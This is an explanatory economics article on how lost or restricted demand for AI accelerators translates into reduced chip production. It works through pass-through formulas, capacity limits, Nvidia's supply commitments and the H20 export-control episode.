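# How reduced demand for AI accelerators translates into changes in chip supply

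## AI chips, the companies that make them, and what a lost purchase can change

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running artificial intelligence models. The main families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. When a buyer leaves the market for these chips, by choice or because a government has barred the sale, manufacturers may make fewer chips, or make the same number and sell them to other buyers. The outcome depends on how the remaining buyers and the manufacturers respond to price, and on how much time they have to respond.

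Take a cloud company that cancels an order for 100,000 accelerators. The number is large but realistic. By the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chips* (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI hardware), Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, so the cancelled order would equal an eighth of three months' shipments of one chip family. Four things can happen next:

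- Another buyer takes the chips, perhaps at a slightly lower price. The world has as many accelerators as before, with a different owner.
- The chips go into a warehouse. They exist, but nobody computes anything on them. Export controls have had this effect: when Epoch AI estimates chip production, it has to correct for stock that the controls stranded and that the designers then wrote down in their accounts.
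- The factories make fewer chips, because the designer cuts its orders for the months ahead.
- The chipmakers build less capacity, and fewer chips come out several years later. The largest chipmakers spent less on factories and equipment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counts that caution among the causes of the shortage of 2026.

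A single cancellation can have several of these effects, at once or one after another. Other buyers might take 70,000 of the chips in the first month and leave 30,000 in the warehouse. The designer would then order 30,000 fewer from the factory in the next quarter while it sells that stock, so someone who checked after the first month would have found no lost production.

### The chain of companies

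A cloud company that cancels an order for AI chips is several steps removed from the factories that make them. ASML, a Dutch company at the far end of the supply chain, makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers. The newest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, no other firm has brought an alternative to ASML's EUV machines to market. The ASML customer most relevant here is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which means it makes chips that other companies design.

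Nvidia and AMD design AI chips but own no chip factories. The OECD cites an estimate that Nvidia has over 80% of the market for GPUs used in AI. Its share is smaller when chips that Google and Amazon design, mostly for their own data centres, are also counted. Epoch AI includes those chips and estimates that Nvidia's provide a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power.

Epoch AI calculates that five buyers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. AI laboratories often rent their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of theirs from cloud companies.

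The effect of a cancellation on chip supply depends on who cancels. A laboratory that gives up a lease leaves a cloud company with idle machines, while a cloud company that withdraws an order leaves Nvidia with unsold chips. Production falls only when Nvidia asks TSMC and the memory makers for less, which its existing commitments make difficult. By the end of October 2026 it had promised its suppliers $390 billion for components and manufacturing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Of this, $69 billion falls due by late January 2027, $203 billion in the year after that, and the rest later. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said at the same time that demand still exceeded supply. In that position, Nvidia will look for another customer well before it asks its suppliers for less.

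### What goes into an accelerator

Three things have to come together before anyone can ship an AI chip.

The processor die, or logic die, is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Its executives said in 2024 that 99% of AI accelerators used its technology, and nobody seems to dispute that the share is very high.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor die so that data can reach the processor quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the figures are rounded). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64%. Unlike Nvidia, all three companies manufacture the chips they design.

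Packaging joins the die and the memory into one unit. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's packaging process, Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS). This concentration may be easing a little, as Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* reports that Nvidia has signed agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and is putting billions more into another, SPIL.

Each accelerator needs processor dies, packaging and HBM, so the scarcest of these inputs limits how many chips can be finished. If a quarter's supply includes dies for 1.2 million accelerators, packaging for 1.1 million and HBM for 1 million, the industry ships 1 million. Extra dies would not raise that number, because HBM is the scarce input. CNAS describes packaging as the scarce input in 2023, while by 2026 the tightest limits were on wafers for processor dies and on memory. Most of these inputs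 also go into products other than AI chips.

The effect of a cancelled order depends largely on whether an input is scarce. If memory is scarce, cancelling an order for 100,000 accelerators frees the HBM they would have used, and another customer who was waiting for memory can now have chips. Total output stays the same. Economists would say that this market has unmet demand, meaning that buyers want more at the current price than the factories can make. If nothing is scarce, because every customer already has what it wants at the current price, the freed memory can only go into stock or into some other product.

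### Four things that "supply" can mean

People who disagree about whether chip supply is fixed are often talking about different quantities.

The stock of chips already installed in data centres limits how much AI the world can train and run today. A cancelled order can slow additions to this stock but can't shrink it. The stock is smaller than the number of chips sold because installation takes time. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), cumulative sales up to the end of 2025 equal the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. The equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

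Sales figures record the *chips shipped this quarter*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* aims to count chips that are delivered and ready to install. Its figures are estimates, because the companies do not consistently publish unit sales. For most of these figures, the high end of the range is about twice the low end, which makes small changes in world supply hard to detect.

The *chips being made* are a stage earlier than the shipments. In the model that Epoch AI uses, the factory makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. The effect of our cloud company's cancellation therefore depends heavily on when it cancels. If it cancels a month before delivery, the dies and their memory are already in finished packages, so these chips will exist regardless. If it cancels six months ahead, TSMC may not have started the wafers,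 and the designer can still change what goes on them.

Finally, lost purchases can affect the capacity to make chips, which is measured in wafers per month. Packaging capacity can grow quickly for this business. Industry estimates used by Epoch AI put TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at roughly 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. New factories for advanced dies take two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. A cancellation can leave an existing factory with unused capacity. If enough cancellations persuade TSMC that demand has weakened for good, it may not build the next factory.

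*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls the supply chain inelastic, meaning that entry is hard and producers cannot increase supply quickly. Both points are true, but they concern only increases in supply. A factory running at full capacity can still start fewer wafers next month. Whether the manufacturer would want to do so depends on what it earns from the wafers it would give up.

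### Elasticity and pass-through

"Inelastic" has an exact meaning, which a theatre illustrates well enough. Suppose tickets go from £20 to £22, a rise of 10%, and people buy 5% fewer of them. The *demand elasticity* is the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price, here 5/10, or 0.5. (Economists often write it with a minus sign, since the two move in opposite directions. It is simpler to leave the sign out.)

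*Supply elasticity* is the same ratio for the seller. Tonight it is zero, because the hall has only 500 seats at any price. Over a season, the theatre can add performances. If a 10% higher price leads it to schedule twelve instead of ten, the quantity supplied rises by 20% and the elasticity is 2. The elasticity is higher over a season because the theatre has more time to adjust. The supply of chips also becomes more elastic with time, but factories take years to adjust rather than months.

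Now suppose a school cancels fifty seats. If there is a queue outside, fifty other people sit down and the theatre sells just as many tickets. If there is no queue, the theatre can lower the price until somebody comes, or play to empty seats, and after enough poor evenings it will drop the Tuesday performance. (The comparison breaks down at one point: an empty seat is gone for ever, whereas a chip in a warehouse can still find a buyer next month, though it loses value as newer models appear.)

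*Pass-through* is the share of lost purchases that becomes lost production. If the cloud company cancels 100,000 accelerators and the industry makes 30,000 fewer than it otherwise would have, pass-through is 30%. It would be 0% if other buyers took all the cancelled chips, and 100% if none of them were made. If the price is free to move and there is no queue of unserved buyers, pass-through can be calculated from the two elasticities with a short formula.

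Chips in stock count as made, so if a cancelled order leaves the chips in a warehouse, its pass-through is zero at first. Pass-through rises if the designer later cuts its own orders to run down that stock, even without further cancellations. A pass-through figure therefore means little without the period it covers.

Because chips differ greatly in power, counting chips and counting computing power can give opposite answers about whether supply has fallen. Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for an H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips comes to about 2.3. In March 2026, when uncertainty about the rules held up sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, for which American firms had placed firm orders. The move reduced the number of H200s produced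 but quite possibly increased the total computing power produced. Comparing the H200 with the B200 instead, the think tank IFP estimates that for each H200 exported, Nvidia forgoes making B200s with 1.7 times the H200's processing performance.

### Lost compared with what?

All of these losses are relative to what demand would otherwise have been, not to last year's level. Rapid growth can hide them. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Suppose quarterly purchases of 100 units would have grown to 250 a year later, but a new restriction removes a tenth of them, or 25 units. With pass-through of 40%, quarterly production is then 240 units, which is 10 fewer than without the restriction but still 2.4 times the level of a year before.

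Even at 100% pass-through, output would be 225. On a path this steep, the industry would have reached that level about six weeks earlier. Nobody can measure pass-through from a chart of chip sales, because Nvidia's data centre revenue rose by 21% in the quarter to October 2026 alone, and a loss of a few per cent would be too small to see against growth that fast. Any estimate has to come from reasoning about prices, queues and capacity, or from earlier industry-wide slumps.

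### Who holds the chips, and how many there are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats how much computing power exists, who owns it and who uses it as three separate questions. The answer to one can change without changing the others. In 2026, for example, Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, to its competitor Anthropic. The deal changed who used the chips, but not who owned them or how many chips factories made.

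Policies that restrict purchases sometimes aim to change who gets chips and sometimes how many there are in total. Sastry and colleagues separate the two in their list of what governments could do with computing power. They class export controls as redistribution because the controls make it harder for particular countries to get chips. A legal limit on how many AI chips the industry may produce in a year would change the overall pace of AI development. A government can choose the restriction but not the pass-through. If it bars one country from buying and the pass-through is near zero, that country's chips go to other buyers. That outcome suits a government worried about a rival, but not one that hoped to slow AI down everywhere. If the pass-through is near 100%, the rival still goes without and friendly buyers gain nothing, but the world total falls, as the second government wanted.

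CNAS argues that the allocation of chips is zero-sum for now, so every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. This assumes a pass-through of zero, which is reasonable for 2026 because factories are full and customers are queuing. But CNAS also expects market forces to raise supply over the following years as demand from AI companies reaches the factories. If supply responds to demand in this way, lower demand should eventually lead to fewer factories, and some of the chips that China does not buy will never be made, so American companies will not get them.

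A government that wanted to hold chips back without this effect would have to keep buying them. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "compute reserve", in which a public authority buys most or all of the leading chips at market prices and releases them at the pace it thinks safe. AI developers would get fewer chips for a time, but TSMC and the memory makers would still have a customer and a reason to build.

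## How elasticities divide a fall in demand between price and output

When a buyer leaves a market where the price is free to move, the price falls until sales and production match again. At the lower price, the remaining buyers buy more chips and the makers produce fewer. The elasticities of demand and supply determine how much of the lost demand the remaining buyers replace and how much production falls.

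Suppose the industry sells 2 million accelerators a quarter, and buyers who purchased 100,000 of them then leave the market. Let Q be the 2 million, R the 100,000, s the supply elasticity, and d the demand elasticity of the remaining buyers. Let x be the fraction by which the price falls (0.05 for a 5% fall).

1. The makers cut output by s × x × Q. (With s = 1, a 5% lower price means 5% fewer chips.)
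2. The remaining buyers take d × x × Q more chips than before.
3. The price stops falling once these amounts add up to the lost purchases: s × x × Q + d × x × Q = R.
4. Hence x = R / (Q × (s + d)).
5. Putting this x into step 1 gives the result:

Fall in output = R × s / (s + d)

The fraction s / (s + d) is the pass-through. With a demand elasticity of 1, the example works out as follows.

| Supply elasticity | Fall in price | Extra chips that other buyers take | Fall in output | Pass-through |
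|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 90,900 | 9,100 | 9% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 25,000 | 75,000 | 75% |

The formula for the fall in output doesn't contain Q, so the size of the market affects how far the price falls but not how many fewer chips are made. The two elasticities affect output only through their ratio. If both double, the price falls half as far, but output falls by the same amount as before.

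The derivation makes two approximations. Step 2 treats the remaining buyers as the whole market, which is close enough when 5% of purchases have gone but needs a correction when a restriction covers half the market. The formula also treats the supply and demand curves as straight lines near the old price. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Cumulative elasticity factor derivation*, which reaches the same fraction with a diagram, notes that the formula is exact only as the shift in demand shrinks towards zero. The error is small for modest changes. If both elasticities are 1 at every price and a tenth of the buyers of every kind leave, output falls by 5.1%, compared with 5% under the formula. If half of them leave, it falls by 29%, compared with 25%.

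Estimating the change in the world's supply of AI accelerators requires the elasticity of demand for all accelerators, which is easy to confuse with the elasticity for one company's chips. Demand for one company's chips is more elastic because buyers can switch between suppliers. When Nvidia's prices fall, some of its extra sales come from people who would otherwise have bought AMD's chips or rented Google's TPUs, so those sales raise Nvidia's output and lower its competitors' output. Suppose the demand elasticity is 3 for Nvidia's chips and 1 for all accelerators, and the supply elasticity is 1. Using Nvidia's figure gives a pass-through of 25%, but the correct pass-through for the world's supply is 50%.

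### The same fraction in taxes and food

This fraction also appears in the theory of who bears a tax. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2013) defines the pass-through rate as the rise in the price that buyers pay for each unit of tax. For a competitive market, it derives a rate of 1 / (1 + d/s), which equals s / (s + d). The paper credits the basic results to the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, who wrote about them in 1871–72.

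Suppose the supply elasticity for chips is 3, the demand elasticity is 1, and a government charges a tax of $1,000 per chip. The buyer then pays $750 more per chip, including the tax, and the seller receives $250 less. The side that responds less to price bears more of the tax, and in this example that side is the buyers.

Sellers respond to a tax on chips in the same way as to a loss of buyers. If a tax would make buyers take 100,000 fewer chips at the old price, sellers face the same gap as if the buyers of those chips had left the market. With these elasticities, they cut production by 75,000 chips in either case. The share of a tax that reaches buyers therefore equals the share of lost purchases that becomes lost production, but only where sellers take the market price as given. When a seller has enough power to set the price, the two shares can be quite different.

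People also use the formula to work out whether giving up meat reduces the number of farm animals. *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound* (Tomasik, 2009) reproduces estimates from a draft book by the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk. They estimate that when someone gives up a pound of chicken, total consumption falls by 0.76 pounds, because other people eat a little more chicken at the lower price. The figure is 0.74 for pork, 0.69 for veal, 0.68 for beef and 0.56 for milk, and giving up one egg reduces consumption by 0.91 eggs.

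By the formula, 0.76 for chicken means that supply is about three times as elastic as demand. For eggs, supply is about ten times as elastic. Norwood and Lusk think the supply of beef, and to a lesser extent of milk, is probably inelastic, which helps explain why the figures for beef and milk are lower. All these estimates depend on how long farmers have had to adjust, because herds take years to grow or shrink.

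Tomasik also points out that farms and shops deal in bulk, so one person's decision not to buy a chicken will almost certainly change nothing. Occasionally it will make a shop order one crate fewer, a reduction of far more than one chicken. The average effect is still 0.76 chickens per decision. Foundries don't reschedule production for every small cancellation either, so a pass-through of 50% on an order for 200 accelerators is best read as an average over many such cancellations.

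A shift in demand for a finished product can also change the price and output of its ingredients. *Some Economic Benefits and Costs of Vegetarianism* (Lusk and Norwood, 2009) found that a large move away from meat would significantly reduce both the price and the production of corn, which farmers feed to livestock.

Food is an easy case for the formula because anyone who wants an egg at the market price can buy one. AI chips differ from food in several ways, some of which completely change how a fall in demand divides between price and output.

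### Unmet demand

Step 3 of the derivation assumes that no customers are waiting. If there is a queue, as in the theatre example, a lost purchase only shortens the queue.

In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand for the company's advanced chips was about three times what it could produce, according to CNAS. Taken literally, this means that if capacity is 100, buyers want 300. If demand fell by 10%, buyers would want 270 and the factories would still make 100. Demand could fall by almost two thirds without reducing output.

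But a customer that expects to receive a third of what it orders has a reason to order more than it needs, or to place the same order twice. According to CNAS, chip buyers double-booked during the pandemic shortage, manufacturers expanded to meet the apparent demand, and many of them ended up with empty capacity and large losses. If duplicates account for most of today's queue and true demand is only 105, the same 10% fall reduces it to 94.5. The factories then have orders for only 94.5, so at an unchanged price output drops by 5.5%.

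The table shows how suddenly the answer changes as the true queue gets shorter.

| True demand (capacity = 100) | After a 10% fall | Fall in output if the price does not change |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | none |
| 150 | 135 | none |
| 111 | 100 | none |
| 105 | 94.5 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 90 | 10% |

For a 10% fall, then, it makes no difference whether demand is three times capacity or one and a half times. It makes a great deal of difference whether demand is 1.15 times capacity or 1.05. (How much of the present queue is real is a matter of evidence, which the next section takes up.)

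The 5.5% is close to an upper limit, because sellers can also cut the price. In the example, 10.5 purchases disappear, and buyers in the queue replace 5 of them. If both elasticities are 1, the lower price leads other buyers to replace half of the remaining 5.5, so output falls by about 2.75%. In general, if U is the unmet demand in the queue, output falls by (R − U) × s / (s + d) when R is larger than U, and does not fall when R is smaller.

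A queue can last only if sellers charge less than buyers would pay. TSMC does this at least partly on purpose. According to CNAS, it reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even at lower prices, because it worries that demand for AI chips may disappear. Long-term contracts also cover much of the capacity for processor wafers and memory, so a new buyer may be unable to get capacity at any price.

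### The bend at full capacity

If TSMC dropped this policy and raised its prices until the queue disappeared, there would be no unmet demand, and the formula would seem to apply again. But it would need two supply elasticities, because a factory at full capacity can cut output more easily than raise it.

The supply curve rises gently until it reaches capacity and then becomes almost vertical. If the market is at that bend, the supply elasticity might be 0.1 for an increase in demand and 3 for a decrease. With a demand elasticity of 1, a new order for 100,000 accelerators would raise output by about 9,100, while a cancellation of the same size would lower it by 75,000. Using an elasticity measured during a boom to predict the effect of a slump will therefore underestimate the loss of production.

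There is good evidence that supply curves bend in this way, though it comes from manufacturing in general. In *Convex Supply Curves*, Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar (2020) combined prices and output for US industries with Federal Reserve figures on how much of each industry's capacity was in use. Because changes in costs also move price and output, they used changes in demand that came from foreign demand for imports, large customer industries, and exchange rates. All three gave similar results. After an increase in demand, industries with a lot of idle capacity raised production twice as much as industries close to their limit, while those close to their limit raised prices six times as much.

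Their estimates translate into pass-through if we assume a demand elasticity of 1:

| Use of capacity in the industry | Price rise for 1% more output | Supply elasticity | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | close to zero | very high | close to 100% |
| Median | 0.3% | 3.3 | 77% |
| High | 0.45–0.61% | 1.6–2.2 | 62–69% |

Even the bottom row of the table is far from zero, because an industry with many plants nearly always has some that can produce a bit more or a bit less, which smooths the bend in its supply curve. Advanced chipmaking has little of this slack, so its supply curve probably bends more sharply than any in the table. CNAS reports that TSMC used about 70% of its 3-nanometre capacity (the process used for the newest accelerators) in early 2025 and close to 100% from late that year. At times it has gone above 100% by running machines harder than planned and postponing maintenance.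 If demand eased a little, TSMC would presumably catch up on that maintenance first, so output might dip slightly even with the order book nearly full.

A full factory can be above the bend in its supply curve. In Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar's model, a plant at its limit charges more than its usual markup over cost. A small fall in demand reduces that markup but not production. Output starts to fall only when the price is so low that the last unit is barely worth making.

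Suppose the demand elasticity is 1 and the price of chips can fall by 20% before output starts to fall. A 10% loss of purchases would then lower the price by about 10% and leave output unchanged. With a 30% loss, the first 20 points would lower the price to this bend in the supply curve. The formula would divide the remaining 10 points between price and output, and at a supply elasticity of 3 output would fall by 7.5%. Overall pass-through to output would be 25%, compared with the 75% that the formula gives for a market already at the bend.

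A foundry's price should have to fall a long way before the foundry cuts output. It has already paid for the building and machines, so running another wafer makes sense at any price above the cost of materials, power and labour. If foundries took the market price as given, they would stay full through almost any slump and the price would collapse. But TSMC left roughly 30% of its 3-nanometre capacity idle in early 2025, which suggests that it was holding its price and accepting lower output.

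### Sellers who set the price

A company with few competitors chooses its own price, knowing that a lower one brings in more customers but earns less from each. Because it doesn't take a market price as given and then decide how much to make, it has no supply curve in the ordinary sense, and so there is no s to put into the formula.

In a hypothetical market, a single seller makes accelerators for $10,000 each, regardless of volume. Demand is linear, with buyers taking 1 million chips at a price of $60,000 and 20,000 more for every $1,000 cut in price. The seller's profit is therefore highest at $60,000. If it then loses 100,000 purchases, its response depends on which buyers have left.

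*The buyers who leave do not care about price.* For example, a government agency that had been buying 100,000 chips regardless of price stops buying. The remaining customers are more sensitive to price, on average, than the original group, so the seller's best price falls to $57,500. The lower price brings in 50,000 extra purchases, so output falls by 50,000, or half the lost purchases (R/2). *The Strategic Industry Supply Curve* (Menezes and Quiggin, 2017) derives this result for any straight-line demand curve and constant cost, and extends it to several identical sellers who each decide how much to produce. With N sellers, output falls by N/(N + 1) of the lost purchases, which is 67% for two sellers, 75% for three and 83% for five. If the sellers compete on price instead, the price already equals cost and can't fall further, so output falls by the full amount.

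*If the buyers who leave are typical*, the seller loses a tenth of every kind of customer. It has 10% fewer potential sales at each price, but a given price change still affects the same share of sales, so $60,000 is still the best price. Sales drop to 900,000. Nobody else buys the missing 100,000 chips because the price hasn't fallen, so pass-through is 100%. This holds for a demand curve of any shape, as long as the cost per chip is constant.

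Suppose the buyers who leave are more price-sensitive than the rest, with a demand elasticity of 3. The seller had been keeping its price down partly to retain them. Without them, it raises the price to $65,000, loses some of its remaining customers, and sells 825,000 accelerators. Output falls by 175,000 although only 100,000 purchases disappeared initially. Pass-through is 175%, so it can exceed the usual range of 0% to 100%.

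The R/2 result also depends on the demand curve being a straight line. To the seller, losing 100,000 purchases that did not depend on price is the same as having an outside supplier serve them. Weyl and Fabinger show that when such a supplier appears, a monopolist's output falls by 1 − ρ for each unit the outsider supplies, where ρ is the monopolist's tax pass-through rate. With a straight-line demand curve and constant cost, ρ is one half, which gives R/2 again.

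For a demand curve with the same elasticity at every price, ρ is greater than 1, as Baraldi and Rojas note in their summary of the theory. If that elasticity is 2, ρ is also 2, and the monopolist cuts its price so far that it gains two new purchases for each one it lost, so its output rises. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2021), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, showed that Weyl and Fabinger's formulas for outside supply are correct only for very small quantities or for straight-line demand. The R/2 result for straight-line demand therefore holds for a loss of any size that leaves the seller in business, but the rise in output under constant elasticity holds only for small losses. Planning a policy around either result would be rash without knowing the shape of the demand curve, which is hard to determine when sellers publish so few of their prices.

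Limited capacity makes much of this irrelevant for a time. Suppose our seller would like to make 1 million chips but TSMC can supply only 800,000. The seller sells all 800,000 at $70,000 each. If a tenth of every kind of buyer then leaves, its ideal output drops to 900,000, which is still more than TSMC can supply. It still sells 800,000, but the price falls to about $65,600. Pass-through, which was 100% in this case without the limit, is now zero until a fifth of the buyers have left.

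### Which assumptions fit AI chips

The textbook formula assumes that sellers take the price as given and that the price moves until everyone willing to pay it can buy. Neither assumption holds in a market with so few suppliers and a queue of customers. The rationing case fits 2026 best. As long as the queue is real and longer than the fall in demand, we can put pass-through over the first months at or near zero without knowing an elasticity.

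Once the queue has gone, market power at several stages of the chain matters more than the formula allows. When a designer with no competitors buys from a foundry with no competitors, each adds its own markup. In the straight-line example, if each charges a single price per unit, losing R purchases that did not depend on price cuts output by R/4, because both companies accept lower margins to keep sales up. Real supply agreements usually fix quantities as well as prices, so R/4 is less useful as an estimate than as evidence that output can fall by less than R/2.

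The rule for several sellers fits memory better than processor dies, because memory makers decide how much capacity to build well before they know the price, roughly as the sellers in that model do. The rule gives 75% for three equal producers, but SK Hynix alone has half the market.

Private contracts, by contrast, make it easier for Nvidia to cut prices. A textbook monopolist hesitates to do so because every customer gets the discount. Nvidia can offer better terms to one cloud company without telling the others, so it can resell 100,000 cancelled chips with only a modest loss of other revenue. These discounts make it more likely that chips already on order will find another buyer, and they hide the fall in price from outsiders.

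Which buyers leave may matter more than any of the factors above. A general loss of confidence in AI would remove customers of every kind, and a seller with spare capacity would have little reason to lower its price, so output would fall by nearly as much as demand. If the buyer that leaves had been willing to pay almost anything, a price cut would win back part of the lost volume. Elasticities near the current price aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

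According to CNAS, TSMC's C. C. Wei said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. If he is right, the rationing case is temporary, and the price responses in this section will start to apply as TSMC's new capacity opens. They would apply sooner if many of the queued orders were duplicates, because customers tend to cancel duplicates when they see the shortage ending.

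## The first months: other buyers, stocks and reassigned capacity

A fall in demand reaches the factories late because customers have already contracted to buy most of the chips due in the next few months, at agreed prices, and many of those chips are in production. At first, the outcome depends less on elasticities than on how far along the cancelled chips are and what the designer does with its reserved capacity.

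### Which chips a cancellation can still stop

In its estimates of component use, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the processor wafer about 10 weeks before the accelerator is sold (the plausible range is 8 to 14 weeks). Packaging, which adds the memory, begins about 8 weeks before the sale. The 16 weeks given earlier for the die comes from another Epoch AI model, and both that figure and the 10 weeks are approximate. TSMC starts work on a wafer months before finishing it.

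| Time until delivery | State of the chip | What a cancellation can still change |
|---|---|---|
| More than about six months | A reservation for wafers, memory and packaging | The designer can order another product, or less of everything |
| About 10 weeks to six months | A wafer in the factory | TSMC can abandon the wafer but can't turn it into a different chip. The memory is still free for other uses |
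| 8 to 10 weeks | A finished die | The designer can store the die and package something else |
| Less than 8 weeks | In packaging, assembly or testing | Almost nothing |

Suppose the cloud company's 100,000 accelerators are scheduled to arrive evenly over 13 weeks, and it cancels on the day the first ones are due. About 61,500 are already in packaging or past it. Another 15,400 are finished dies without memory, and the wafers for the last 23,100 are still in the factory. If the company had cancelled three months earlier, packaging would not have begun on any of them, and all their memory could have gone into other chips.

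A designer that can stop production of a chip may prefer to sell it to another buyer. Nvidia sells the same GPU to many customers, so when one cancels, the easiest response is to ship the chips to the next customer in the queue. Amazon builds Trainium for its own data centres, so if it cut back, the finished chips would have no obvious second buyer. Other designers could still use the wafers and memory that Amazon no longer needed.

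### Capacity that Nvidia has already booked

Suppliers plan production well ahead, so a chip designer must reserve capacity before it knows exactly what it will sell. Nvidia had supply commitments of $50.3 billion in October 2025. Tom's Hardware puts the total at $119 billion in April 2026 and $279 billion in July, before it reached the $390 billion mentioned earlier. Multi-year memory agreements account for most of the latest increase.

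Nvidia seems to have promised to buy nearly everything it expects to need for the year to January 2028. Its commitments for that year are $203 billion. It expects revenue to grow by about 75% that year, with a gross margin of 72–73%. Given its results and forecast for the current year, that implies the goods it sells over those 12 months will cost it a little over $200 billion. The two figures don't cover quite the same chips, because purchases run some months ahead of sales.

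Epoch AI estimates that a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, costs about $6,400 to produce, and Nvidia's founder Jensen Huang said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. If Nvidia has already committed to paying for the parts, it saves very little by not making the chip, so selling it for $20,000 is much better than not selling it, as long as the discount doesn't spread to other customers.

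Prepayments have the same effect, because the buyer has already paid. Nvidia had prepaid $3.5 billion for supply and capacity by late October 2025, according to *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a summary of its quarterly filing. Colette Kress has since indicated that the company could offer suppliers more prepayments or other financial help so they can expand faster.

In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) warns that it "may be unable to reduce these commitments" if demand differs from its expectations. Suppliers will probably enforce the commitments more firmly when fewer other buyers want the capacity. During a shortage, a memory maker loses little by releasing Nvidia from part of an order, since it can sell the memory to AMD or Google. In a slump, it would struggle to find another buyer, so it has a strong reason to hold Nvidia to the order. The commitments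 should therefore support production most when it would otherwise fall fastest.

Chip designers can't build up stocks indefinitely. Nvidia's accounts include settlements of purchase obligations it no longer needed, and a designer with too much stock will eventually sign smaller contracts. But for the first year or so after demand falls, existing purchase commitments suggest that production will continue, prices will fall and stocks will grow.

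Nvidia also has some choice about what it makes with the capacity it has reserved. According to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), Nvidia has booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers of CoWoS packaging for 2026, more than half of TSMC's expected output. Some parts fit several products. For example, the older H200 and the newer B200 use the same type of memory stack, so Nvidia can move stacks from one to the other without any changes by its suppliers. Switching between chips that use different memory or a different TSMC process takes longer because the suppliers have to adjust their production.

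### The H20: a chip with one market

Nvidia designed the H20, a heavily weakened version of its Hopper chips, to comply with US limits on exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold around 350,000 a quarter in late 2024 and early 2025, at roughly $10,000 to $13,000 each in 2025.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for excess stock and purchase obligations, about 10% of the quarter's revenue. In the quarter to July 2026, such provisions came to about 1% of revenue.

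The charge covered both finished chips and purchase commitments. Epoch AI reports that $1.9 billion of it was for H20s in stock, which at their production cost comes to 600,000–700,000 chips, or nearly two quarters of sales. Other reported estimates of the number of chips affected by the rule are consistent with this. Most of the remaining $2.6 billion was presumably for components and capacity that Nvidia had ordered but not yet turned into chips.

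The rule came too late to prevent the production of these 600,000–700,000 chips, so pass-through for them was zero. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished about three quarters of them between February and April 2025, so the factories had made many of the dies by the start of 2025.

Few of the chips seem to have reached the customers they were made for. The US government granted some licences in August 2025, but according to Nvidia's annual report, sales under them brought in only about $60 million. At 2025 prices that is around 5,000 chips, less than 1% of the stock. By then US restrictions were no longer the only obstacle. In Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), Kress said that large orders had "never materialized", and blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition within China.

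Written-down chips can still be sold, and some H20s may have gone elsewhere. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia recorded a gain of $501 million from selling stock it had written down and from settling purchase obligations, but that figure covers all products. AMD had a similar problem with its MI308X but a better result. It wrote down $800 million of stock in 2025, then reversed $360 million of that late in the year, when it received licences and sold the chips.

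Nvidia presumably stopped making H20s for China, but the effect on world supply later in 2025 is harder to establish because it depends on whether other chips used the capacity. Other chips probably did use the memory capacity, since HBM supply became extremely tight in the second half of the year.

It is less certain that the packaging capacity freed by the H20 was reassigned, and some of it may have been idle for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips used 99% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 83% in the second. The share fell mainly because TSMC was expanding quickly. But Epoch AI also cites industry reports that stock built up in mid-2025 in the version of CoWoS used for Hopper chips, such as the H20, while the version for Blackwell remained in short supply.

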